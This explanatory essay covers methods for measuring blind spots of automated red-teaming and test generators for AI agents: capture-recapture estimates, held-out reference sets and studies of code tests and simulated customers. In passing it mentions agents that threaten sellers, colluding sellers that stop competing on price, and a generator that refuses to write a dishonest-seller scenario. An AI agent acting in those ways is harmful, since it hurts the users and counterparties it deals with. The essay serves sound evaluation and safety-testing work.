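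The 2021 method excludes this case by requiring every kind of member to have some chance of appearing on both lists. Recorded features can therefore correct for failures that are hard for both generators to find, but not for a kind of failure that one of them can't find at all. If someone has found a failure of that kind, the missing overlap still shows the developer where to send another tester.

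### Failures that leave no trace

Now suppose the marketplace has another 1,000 failure types, which occur only when ten thousand agents trade at once. None of the testers simulates a market that large. All seven counts stay the same, so the three-list estimate is still 200, although the true total is 1,200. More runs, a fourth list of the same kind or a more sophisticated model would not change this.

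Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, give a short proof for repeated searches. If a share $\lambda$ of the population has a catch rate of zero, the expected proportions of the population caught once, twice and so on are all multiplied by $1-\lambda$. The proportions among the members caught don't change, and the data contain only those.

Assuming that every failure type has some minimum chance of being found isn't enough to avoid the problem. Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, showed that the total can't be determined without extra conditions if catch rates vary, and a minimum chance was a natural condition to try. But Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, proved that reasonable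 descriptions of how catch rates vary can predict essentially the same data from populations of very different sizes. The population size is then *not identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't determine it.

In *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, Link (2004) constructed two populations in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught in six searches. Both produce exactly the same pattern of catches, but for every 100 animals seen, one has 22 unseen and the other has 15. In another pair, based on two standard distributions, the predicted data are nearly identical, but the numbers unseen are 83 and 156.

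Link's published reply to Holzmann and colleagues gives the simplest illustration, adapted here to an agent. Suppose a generator's four runs find 65 failure types, of which 28 turn up once, 18 twice, 12 three times and seven in every run. These counts fit a population of about 85 types in which three quarters have a catch rate of 25% and the rest have a rate of 75%. They fit equally well a population of 128 types whose catch rates follow a certain smooth curve, with many of them close to zero. The developer can't tell from the four runs which total is right. Chao's estimate is 81, which is below both.

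*Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that, without assumptions about how catch rates vary, the estimates it studies also end up at a lower bound. This is the highest lower bound the data can support, but it may be well below the true value.

Holzmann and colleagues respond that the total is identifiable if the analyst assumes a particular kind of distribution. If failure types fall into $m$ groups with different non-zero catch rates, for example, the generator needs at least $2m$ runs. The same condition applies to lists from different testers. The marketplace has three groups, so it would need six testers. Petri's five auditors would be enough for only two groups. But Link objects that analysts usually choose the distribution for convenience and can't tell from the data whether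 they chose well.

Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, suggest estimating the number of members whose chance of being found at least once exceeds a threshold, such as 10%, rather than the size of the whole population. In one run each of A, B and the people, the marketplace's three groups have chances of 80%, 36% and 20%. With a threshold of 30%, the target is 170 types, and with a threshold of 10% it is 200. Neither figure includes the 1,000 types that need a huge market, so the estimate covers less, but the tests can support it.

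### Choosing an assumption and varying it

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, argue that every estimated total depends on an assumption, which the data can't test, about how the members on the lists relate to those missing from all of them. Two models can fit the lists equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals, so analysts have to justify the assumption from what they know about how the lists were made.

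Their example is the number of civilians killed in Kosovo between March and June 1999. Four lists contained 4,400 deaths. An earlier analysis had assumed no four-way interaction among the lists, which gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths (95% interval 5,304 to 28,579). With four lists, this assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and hardly anyone can judge whether such a ratio is plausible. A developer who adds a fourth or fifth generator would have the same difficulty.

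Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues assumed instead that two of the lists, from the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were independent. Both organizations had interviewed refugees in similar places, and neither had sought or avoided witnesses who had spoken to other researchers. Their lists contained 1,528 and 685 deaths, with 108 in common, so the estimate is 1,528 × 685/108, or about 9,691, with an interval of 8,074 to 11,308. The other two lists don't affect this figure.

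They then asked how wrong the assumption might be. Human Rights Watch chose some regions because of reported abuses, so a death on its list may have been more likely to appear on the other list. If the odds were about 1.4 times as high, the estimate would rise to 12,942. Reaching the earlier figure of 16,941 would require odds about twice as high, which they consider strong dependence.

A developer can do the same with two generators. Sun and colleagues' formula for two lists is

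$$N=\text{types found}+\text{OR}\times\frac{n_{10}\,n_{01}}{n_{11}},$$

where OR is the odds ratio between the lists. In the marketplace, A alone finds 30 types, B alone finds 40 and both find 30, so the total is 100 + 40 × OR. It is 140 if the generators are independent, 200 at the true odds ratio of 2.5, and 300 at an odds ratio of 5.

Tests with planted failures could suggest a plausible range for the odds ratio, because the experimenter knows how many failures both testers missed. In Song's experiment, the odds ratio between Claude and GPT-5.4 was 35 × 65/(21 × 29), or 3.7, which would put the marketplace estimate at about 250. The errors two reviewers find in finished texts may be more or less correlated than the failures two generators find, so 3.7 is only a starting point until someone runs the equivalent test on agents.

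For three lists, Sun and colleagues let the three-way term vary between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, which multiplies the unseen count by anything from $e^{-\gamma}$ to $e^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma=0.7$, the marketplace's 80 unseen types could be anywhere from 40 to 160. For the Brussels data, with the same range of assumptions and sampling error included, one of their methods gives an interval of 404 to 3,494 people and the other gives no upper limit.

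### What to report

Only the number of failures found needs no assumption about dependence. A careful report would begin with that number, then add a lower bound and give each further estimate with the assumption behind it. The figures for one run each of A, B and the people would look like this.

| Assumption | Total number of failure types |
|---|---|
| None beyond correct judging and matching | At least 120 |
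| A and B are independent or positively dependent | At least about 140 |
| The odds ratio between A and B is between 1 and 4 | 140–260 |
| No three-way interaction among A, B and the people | 200 |
| A three-way interaction changes the unseen count by up to a factor of two | 160–280 |
| Some types may be beyond every tester's reach | No upper limit |

These ranges don't include sampling error, which the report should give separately. It should also describe who ran each search, what they knew about the other searches and which situations none of them tried. Readers need those details to judge which row of the table to believe.

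Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend giving no estimate of the total if no assumption about dependence can be justified. A developer who has only repeated runs of generator A cannot justify one, and can report Chao's estimate only as a lower bound on what A can find.

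## Failures found by people as a held-out reference set

Any estimate of undiscovered failures depends on an assumption about how the testers' searches are related. A developer can avoid that assumption by instead measuring the share of known failures that the generator finds. People first test the agent and record its failures. The developer withholds this *reference set* from the generator, runs the generator on the same version of the agent, and counts how many of the listed failures it finds as the number of runs grows.

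In the invented marketplace, people find 40 of the 200 failure types in one run. On average, 24 of the 40 are among the 120 types that both generators can catch, 10 are among the 50 that only generator B can catch, and 6 are among the 30 that neither can catch. The table shows how many of the 40 each generator should find.

| Runs | Found by generator A | Found by generator B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 |
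| 3 | 21 | 26 |
| 5 | 23 | 30 |
| 10 | 24 | 33 |
| Unlimited | 24 | 34 |

After one run, A has found 12 of the 40 failures on the list, a recall of 30% with a 95% interval of about 18 to 45%. With more runs, its recall levels off at 24 of 40, or 60%, which is the share of the listed failures that A can find. Because the list has only 40 failures, the interval around that 60% is still about 45 to 74%.

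The same 12 matches produced the correct capture–recapture estimate in the marketplace, but only because the people are equally likely to catch every type of failure. The recall figure is true of the 40 listed failures whether or not that condition holds, and the developer also learns which ones A missed. Unlike planted errors, the listed failures are ones the agent really has.

Low recall isn't alarming in itself, because a second team of people exactly as good as the first would find only 8 of the 40 failures in one run. Developers should therefore have a second team search too, and compare the generator's recall with that team's rather than with a perfect score.

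Comparing two generators on the same list is more informative than comparing two separate tests. With enough runs, B finds ten of the listed failures that A doesn't, and A finds none that B doesn't. If A and B were equally likely to be the one that found each of those ten, the same generator would find all ten only about once in 500 times. This shows that B can find failures A can't, but the developer still needs the crossed design to tell whether shared origin is the reason.

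### Rare finds and unreachable ones

When A's recall levels off, 16 failures remain uncaught. A may be unable to catch some of them, while others may just need more runs. A failure with a catch rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of being missed in all 300 independent runs, so 300 runs without a catch put the catch rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

One series of 300 runs tests all 16 failures at once, but testing more failures makes it more likely that at least one is missed by chance. The developer can get a bound that holds for all 16 together by allowing each failure only a 0.05/16 chance of being missed, which raises the bound to about 1.9%.

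Whether a 1% catch rate amounts to a blind spot depends on how many times the developer runs the generator. A developer who runs it 50 times before each release has a 39% chance of finding such a failure, and one who runs it 500 times has a 99% chance.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a 400-run study of language models attacking a computer system, recommends at least 30 runs for each pair of attacker and target. Thirty runs are enough to measure how consistently an attacker succeeds, but if none succeed, they rule out only catch rates above about 10%.

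The study also recommends logging provider faults, such as overloaded servers, separately from refusals and failures of ability. Its first draft had mixed them up. An attempt that ended because a server was busy shouldn't count towards the 300. A refusal should count, but separately, because a generator that won't write a dishonest seller has a blind spot that a different instruction might remove.

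### Retrying with hints

More runs can't show why a generator keeps missing a failure. To find out, the developer can reveal the answer in stages.

| What the generator receives | Likely explanation if the failure first appears at this stage |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, only more runs | It finds the failure rarely |
| A topic, such as "sellers who change their offers" | It can write the scenario but doesn't think of it |
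| A full description of the situation | It needs the whole idea but can carry it out |
| The scenario that the people used | It can't write or steer the scenario itself |

If a failure doesn't reappear when the scenario people used to find it is replayed, a generator that misses the failure may not be to blame. The judge may have missed the failure, the developer may have changed the agent, or the agent may fail only occasionally. It therefore makes sense to replay each of these scenarios several times before testing any generator, and to record how often it still produces the failure.

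Suppose that, of A's 16 missing failures, nine appear after a topic hint, four after a full description and three only when A replays the people's scenario. The developer could then fix most of the gap by writing better instructions. A's unaided recall would still be 24 of 40, because finding a failure with a hint shows only what the generator can do once someone else has had the idea. The same applies to Petri when people write its seeds, because those seeds are already hints. Recall measured with them is weak evidence of how well the auditor would do with seeds it invented itself.

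Hints could also make an origin effect easier to interpret. If each generator needs more topic hints when testing its own family's agent than when testing the other family's, but follows the hints equally well for both, then shared origin affects which topics it proposes unprompted but not its ability to write scenarios about them.

### A large comparison in programming

The closest large study deals with computer programs, which are easier to check than conversations. It uses LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems whose test inputs are produced with help from a language model and whose expected outputs come from a correct program. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected model-written solutions that had passed these tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. LeetCode rejected 20%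 of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

This kind of reference suits a study of blind spots because the mistakes were in the models' own programs and an outside test found them. But the 40% is the share of passing solutions that were wrong, not the share of wrong solutions that LiveCodeBench missed. Suppose 100 solutions to hard problems passed and 40 of them were wrong. LiveCodeBench's recall would be 90% (360/400) if it had already rejected 360 other wrong solutions, but only 50% if it had rejected 40. The comparison also doesn't distinguish tests generated by a related model from tests of another origin.

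In a second experiment, which is more relevant to tests and solutions that share an origin, Ma and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models to write 50 tests for each problem, including the expected answers. Many of the tests were invalid, and the valid ones often caught fewer than 60% of wrong programs. On problems from the contest site AtCoder, the models' solutions did much better on the models' own tests than on the official ones. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign of blind spots, but the tests could simply have been weak. Only running another model's tests on the same solutions would show whether it mattered which model wrote the tests.

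Ma and colleagues built TCGBench for their main measurements. It contains 1,840 problems from three contest sites and an average of 36.66 wrong submissions by human contestants per problem, about 67,000 in all. Its *detection rate* is the share of these wrong programs that a set of tests catches, which is recall on a fixed list. Its *verifier accuracy* is the share of problems for which the tests catch every wrong program.

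Ma and colleagues also developed SAGA, a method in which the model uses human-written code to write tests. For each problem, the model reads ten correct solutions, along with wrong submissions and the same contestants' later corrections. The table shows results with 50 tests per problem on a subset of 270 recent problems.

| Method | Wrong programs caught | Problems with every wrong program caught |
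|---|---|---|
| Model writes complete tests (TestChain) | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| Random inputs, as in LiveCodeBench | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA with correct human solutions only | 88.0% | 26.1% |
| SAGA with both kinds of human material | 90.6% | 32.6% |

The problems in this subset have about 41 wrong programs each. If every wrong program had the same 90.6% chance of being caught, independently of the others, SAGA's tests would catch all 41 for less than 2% of problems. They actually caught every wrong program for a third of problems. The misses must therefore be concentrated in some of the problems, as we would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's argument about difficulty.

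SAGA can be seen as a very generous hint, and smaller hints helped less. When Ma and colleagues added only simple facts from human solutions, such as boundary values, to the two basic methods, verifier accuracy on AtCoder problems rose by about four or five percentage points. The full method reached 41%, compared with 22% for twice as many random tests. Wrong submissions seem to contribute something that correct ones can't. On problems from Codeforces, another contest site, removing the wrong submissions and doubling the number of correct solutions lowered verifier accuracy from 47% to 39%.

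The full version of SAGA reads wrong submissions that apparently come from the same pool as those used to score it, so its score isn't a clean held-out result. The version that reads only correct solutions avoids this problem, and its rate of catching wrong programs is still seven points higher than that of random inputs.

Ma and colleagues also mixed random tests from different models. On Codeforces problems, they scored each mixture by its average verifier accuracy as the number of tests grew to 50. DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 0.20 and Qwen2.5-72B alone 0.17, but the two together scored 0.26. So a second model, even a weaker one, can add tests that the better model lacks. The third model was a small Qwen2.5 model, so a same-family pair can be compared with cross-family pairs, but Ma and colleagues don't discuss the results by family.

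### Why more tests stop helping

With random inputs, the detection rate on AtCoder problems had levelled off at about 83% after 100 tests. Ma and colleagues explain this with a formula from survey statistics. If each test catches an error with average probability $\bar p$, and any two tests' catches have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, then $n$ tests are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

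independent ones. As $n$ grows, this number approaches $1/\bar\rho$, so the detection rate approaches

$$1-(1-\bar p)^{1/\bar\rho}.$$

If each test has a 10% chance of catching an error and the correlation between tests is 0.2, any number of tests is equivalent to at most five independent ones. The chance of catching the error is then at most $1-0.9^5$, or 41%.

| Tests | Detection rate if independent | Detection rate if correlation is 0.2 |
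|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 31% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 40% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 41% |

Ma and colleagues call this an approximate upper bound, and the actual share of failure types found can exceed it. The derivation matches only the average and variance of the number of catches, which don't determine how often that number is zero. Suppose that in each run, a generator has a 50% chance of catching each of half the failure types and a 1% chance of catching each of the rest. Its average catch rate is 25.5%, and the correlation across types between two runs' catches is 0.32. The formula gives a ceiling of 61%, but 500 runs would find more than 99% of the types.

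For generator A in the marketplace, the formula errs in the other direction, giving a ceiling of 71% when A's reach is 60%. The formula explains well why returns diminish, but it can't distinguish failures a generator rarely finds from those it can't find, which only many more runs, or hints, can do.

### Errors that people make

The wrong programs in TCGBench are errors that people made, rather than model failures that people found. Only failures of the agent under test belong in a reference set for measuring a generator's blind spots.

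A list of the ways human buyers lose money in negotiations might include giving in from tiredness after four hours. A generator that never writes a four-hour negotiation would lose recall on that list, even though the agent may not have this weakness. The list might also omit the agent's habit of accepting the first offer, because few human buyers share it.

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the distinction matters. When they mapped wrong programs by how similar their patterns of error were, the models' errors formed tight clusters, while the human errors spread widely. Tests made mostly from model output missed far more of the human errors. Those tests were narrow, but narrow tests may still cover most of what a model gets wrong.

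Some evidence suggests that human errors are useful anyway. Ma and colleagues used SAGA, which draws on people's errors, to write new tests for 101 AtCoder problems that are also in LiveCodeBench. These tests exposed model failures that the existing tests had missed. The average share of problems that models solved fell by 9.6% in relative terms, and two Qwen models swapped places in the ranking.

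In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied 233,300 programs written by five models, of which 73,785 were faulty. They discarded faults that many tests exposed and kept the hardest one to expose for each task and model, which left 6,066. They then assembled sets of model-written tests that exercised as much of the code as possible. On average, these tests triggered 32 to 39% of the faults, depending on how the researchers measured coverage, but detected only 1 or 2%. When a test made a program misbehave, the test's expected answer was usually wrong or too weak to reveal the problem.

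A developer looking only at detection would conclude that the tests never reached the faults. When a model wrote the expected answers from the task description, without seeing the faulty program, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. In a recall study, someone should therefore check the transcripts for listed failures that the generator produced but the judge passed.

Hamidi and colleagues also report that the small artificial faults often used in software testing, which tend to resemble human mistakes, don't resemble the models' mistakes. Their list isn't a human-found reference set either, because model-written tests helped to find the faults, and the list leaves out any fault that no such test could trigger.

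### Repeated entries on the list

Repetition in a reference set can inflate a score. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that most wrong programs repeat a few common errors, so a method that catches only those looks nearly perfect. They represent each wrong program as a row of zeros and ones showing which official tests it fails. They then select a set of rows that overlap as little as possible and in which no row is a combination of others. The resulting benchmark has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs, less than 2% of the wrong programs they started with.

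On 100 problems, tests that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote using LiveCodeBench's method caught nearly all of the wrong programs in the full collection, but just over half of the selected ones. Across the whole benchmark, the best combination of model and method caught less than 63%.

The figure for the full collection measures how many of the errors that contestants submitted the tests would catch, and the figure for the selection measures how many different patterns of error they catch. The selection is also harder because it leaves out programs that fail more than 80% of the official tests. Counting patterns is not quite the same as counting causes. If one program fails only the second test and another fails only the third, a program that fails both is dropped as a combination, even if its mistake is a new one. For agents, a report could give recall both ways, once with each failure type counted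 equally and once with each type weighted by how often it occurs.

Luo and colleagues also found signs that the official tests had gaps. Some programs that had merely given wrong answers on the official tests crashed or ran out of time on model-written ones. To rule out an overloaded server, the researchers reran about 350 of these programs under different loads, and the problem persisted. The programs were already known to be wrong, so the model-written tests revealed new kinds of failure rather than new faulty programs. A recall score doesn't count these new kinds of failure, so a study should list them separately.

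### People and automated attackers

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the success rates of manual and automated attacks on each challenge. Automated attacks succeeded more often on most challenges, especially where systematic exploration or pattern matching helped. People sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning.

This pattern fits the idea that people can supply what a generator lacks, but it doesn't measure a blind spot, because a challenge sets the goal in advance and nobody has to think of what might go wrong. Success rates can also differ widely on a challenge that both groups can solve, for example if people solve it in 20% of sessions and automated attackers in 70%.

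*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two general reasons why such comparisons are difficult: human attackers range from experts to beginners, and a human attempt costs far more than an automated one. Because skill varies, an average over all participants can understate how well a good team would do. Held-out recall avoids part of this problem because it uses the team's pooled finds, however many attempts they took. The generator's time and cost still matter, so a developer might report its recall per hour or per dollar as well as per run.

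*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) says the field has no agreed measure of success and argues that automation should complement human judgement rather than replace it. For failures found by people to serve as a reference set, people and generators would have to test the same agent with the same open brief, and someone who doesn't know who found each failure would have to match them.

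### Simulated customers and real ones

The best evidence on agents comes from replacing simulated users with people. τ-bench tests customer-service agents on airline and retail tasks. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 of these tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 simulators.

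The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate than people did. Zhou and colleagues call them an "easy mode". Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once, stay polite and cooperate when the agent made a mistake. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. An agent that handles vague or impatient customers badly could therefore pass in simulation.

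The results give little sign that it matters whether the simulator and the agent come from the same developer. For each simulator, Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and calculated the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. Among the 12 general-purpose simulators in their main results, the gap averages 11.9 percentage points for the five from OpenAI, which also made the agent, and 12.2 points for the seven from other developers. Different groups of people differed by 8.1 points on the same measure, so a large part of the gap isn't specific to simulation. However, these numbers cover only one agent, and two simulators can produce the same success rate while exposing different failures.

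In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carried out 18 of the retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. Some kinds of failure were more common in simulation than with these participants, and others were less common.

| Share of conversations with this failure | Simulated customers | Groups of real customers |
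|---|---|---|
| Right action, wrong details | 32.2% | 23.2–45.8% |
| Missing action | 17.8% | 15.8–25.3% |
| Unnecessary action | 5.6% | 7.6–13.3% |
| Missing or wrong information in the reply | 31.4% | 12.2–23.6% |

Simulated customers exposed fewer unnecessary actions than any group of people did, and more errors in the agent's replies. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with real customers, while the customer was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. Before building a reference set from such conversations, a developer has to decide whether to count it as an agent failure when the agent can't recover from a customer's mistake. Excluding those cases would remove most of the failures that real customers added.

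All four kinds of failure occurred with both simulated and real customers, so the simulator has no blind spot at this level of detail. As with the broad categories earlier, a finer sorting might show one. Neither research team matched individual failures, but their conversations would allow it. Zhou and colleagues collected three separate batches of human conversations on the same tasks. One batch could serve as the reference set and another as the second human team, whose recall could then be compared with the simulators'.

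Seshadri and colleagues also kept the GPT-4o agent and changed the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from the same developer. With GPT-4o as the customer, the rate was 67.8% and varied least between runs. The researchers suggest that a customer model closer to the agent may give more stable results. But each figure comes from only three runs, and two equally variable simulators would show this large a difference in variation nearly a quarter of the time.

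Both teams tried giving their simulators hints about how to behave, with mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers grew from 18 to 29 points on 50 tasks. A generator can evidently follow a description of human behaviour without reproducing that behaviour's effect on the agent. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite brought the results closer to those of the groups they had represented worst.

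Recall also depends on who judges failure. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. If people decide which failures enter the reference set and the automatic check decides which failures the generator has found, their disagreements will lower recall regardless of how good the scenarios are.

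### Failures first seen in deployment

Users of a released agent provide another reference set. They bring situations that no tester thought of, and their reports can show how often each failure occurs. They can also encounter failures that need a large population of agents and so would never appear in a small simulation.

Failures in deployment have escaped testing before release, so using them as the reference set puts whichever generator did that testing at a disadvantage. Suppose the marketplace's developer runs generator A until it finds nothing new, then fixes all 120 types of failure it can catch. Users later report 20 of the remaining 80. A's recall on those 20 is necessarily zero, while B can find 12 or 13 of them. On the failures that people found before release, A could reach at most 60% recall and B at most 85%. A fair comparison needs either failures from before the fixes or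 an agent that neither generator has tested.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) measured recall on 29 real bugs from the history of Python programs. Tests that a language model wrote with relevant context caught 69% of the bugs, and the existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. The same selection may explain part of this gap. If the human-written tests were already in use when the bugs got through, their low score is weak evidence of how well people test in general. The 69% is a valid measure of the model's recall, but with 29 bugs its 95% interval runs from about 51% to 83%.

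Users notice some failures more readily than others. A buyer whose agent takes the first offer may never learn that a better one came later. Someone therefore has to read a random sample of conversations in full, including those that drew no complaint. The developer should also keep the version of the agent that failed, because a generator can't find a failure in a version that no longer has it.

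### How people's finds can mislead

People have blind spots too, and if they favour the same easy failures as the generators, recall will be too high. In the marketplace, if people caught 40% of the 120 common types instead of 20%, and still caught 20% of the rest, the reference set would contain 64 types, 48 of them within A's reach. A's recall would then level off at 75% instead of 60%. The reference set would also omit failures that need ten thousand agents trading at once.

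Recall is still correct for the failures on the list, as long as it isn't presented as recall on all failures. It also helps to vary who searches for failures. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A team drawn only from the first group would have seen fewer of the agent's failures. In a market of many agents, people who each play one buyer see only their own conversations, so somebody has to read the whole record to notice that two sellers have stopped competing on price.

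Testers increasingly use language models, which can make the reference set less independent of the generator. Suppose half of the 40 finds in the marketplace came from ideas that generator A had suggested. All 20 of those would be within A's reach, as would about 12 of the others, so A's recall would level off at 80%. Banning such help may be unrealistic, but testers can record which model they used for each find, and the developer can then calculate recall with and without the assisted finds. Switching the testers to a model from another family would instead favour generators from that family.

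People also tend to report striking failures. A tester may write up an agent that threatens a seller and ignore one that overpays by 2% every time. Paying testers for each accepted report would probably make this worse. Paying them for their time and having them read assigned transcripts from start to finish reduces the bias, but turns up fewer dramatic failures. If the developer grades each failure's severity before running the generator, they can report recall separately for serious and minor failures.

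Finally, published failures end up in training data. A generator may then reproduce a known failure from memory, which raises its recall without making it better at finding new ones. The agent may also have learned to avoid the published example while keeping the underlying weakness. To limit similar effects, Ma and colleagues used problems from recent contests, and Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because its release predated τ-bench. Seshadri and colleagues also note that Claude Sonnet 4.5's higher figure could reflect prior exposure to the benchmark as well as greater ability. A developer can keep the reference set private and compare recall on failures found before and after the generator's training cutoff. Much lower recall on the later failures would suggest memorization, unless those failures are also harder.

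Even a private list is no longer held out once a developer sees which of the 40 failures A missed and rewrites A's instructions until it finds them. Zhou and colleagues recommend separate human conversations for improving a simulator and for evaluating it. Splitting a list of only 40 failures in half would widen the interval around a recall of 30% from about 18–45% to about 15–52%, so each round of improvement calls for more human testing.
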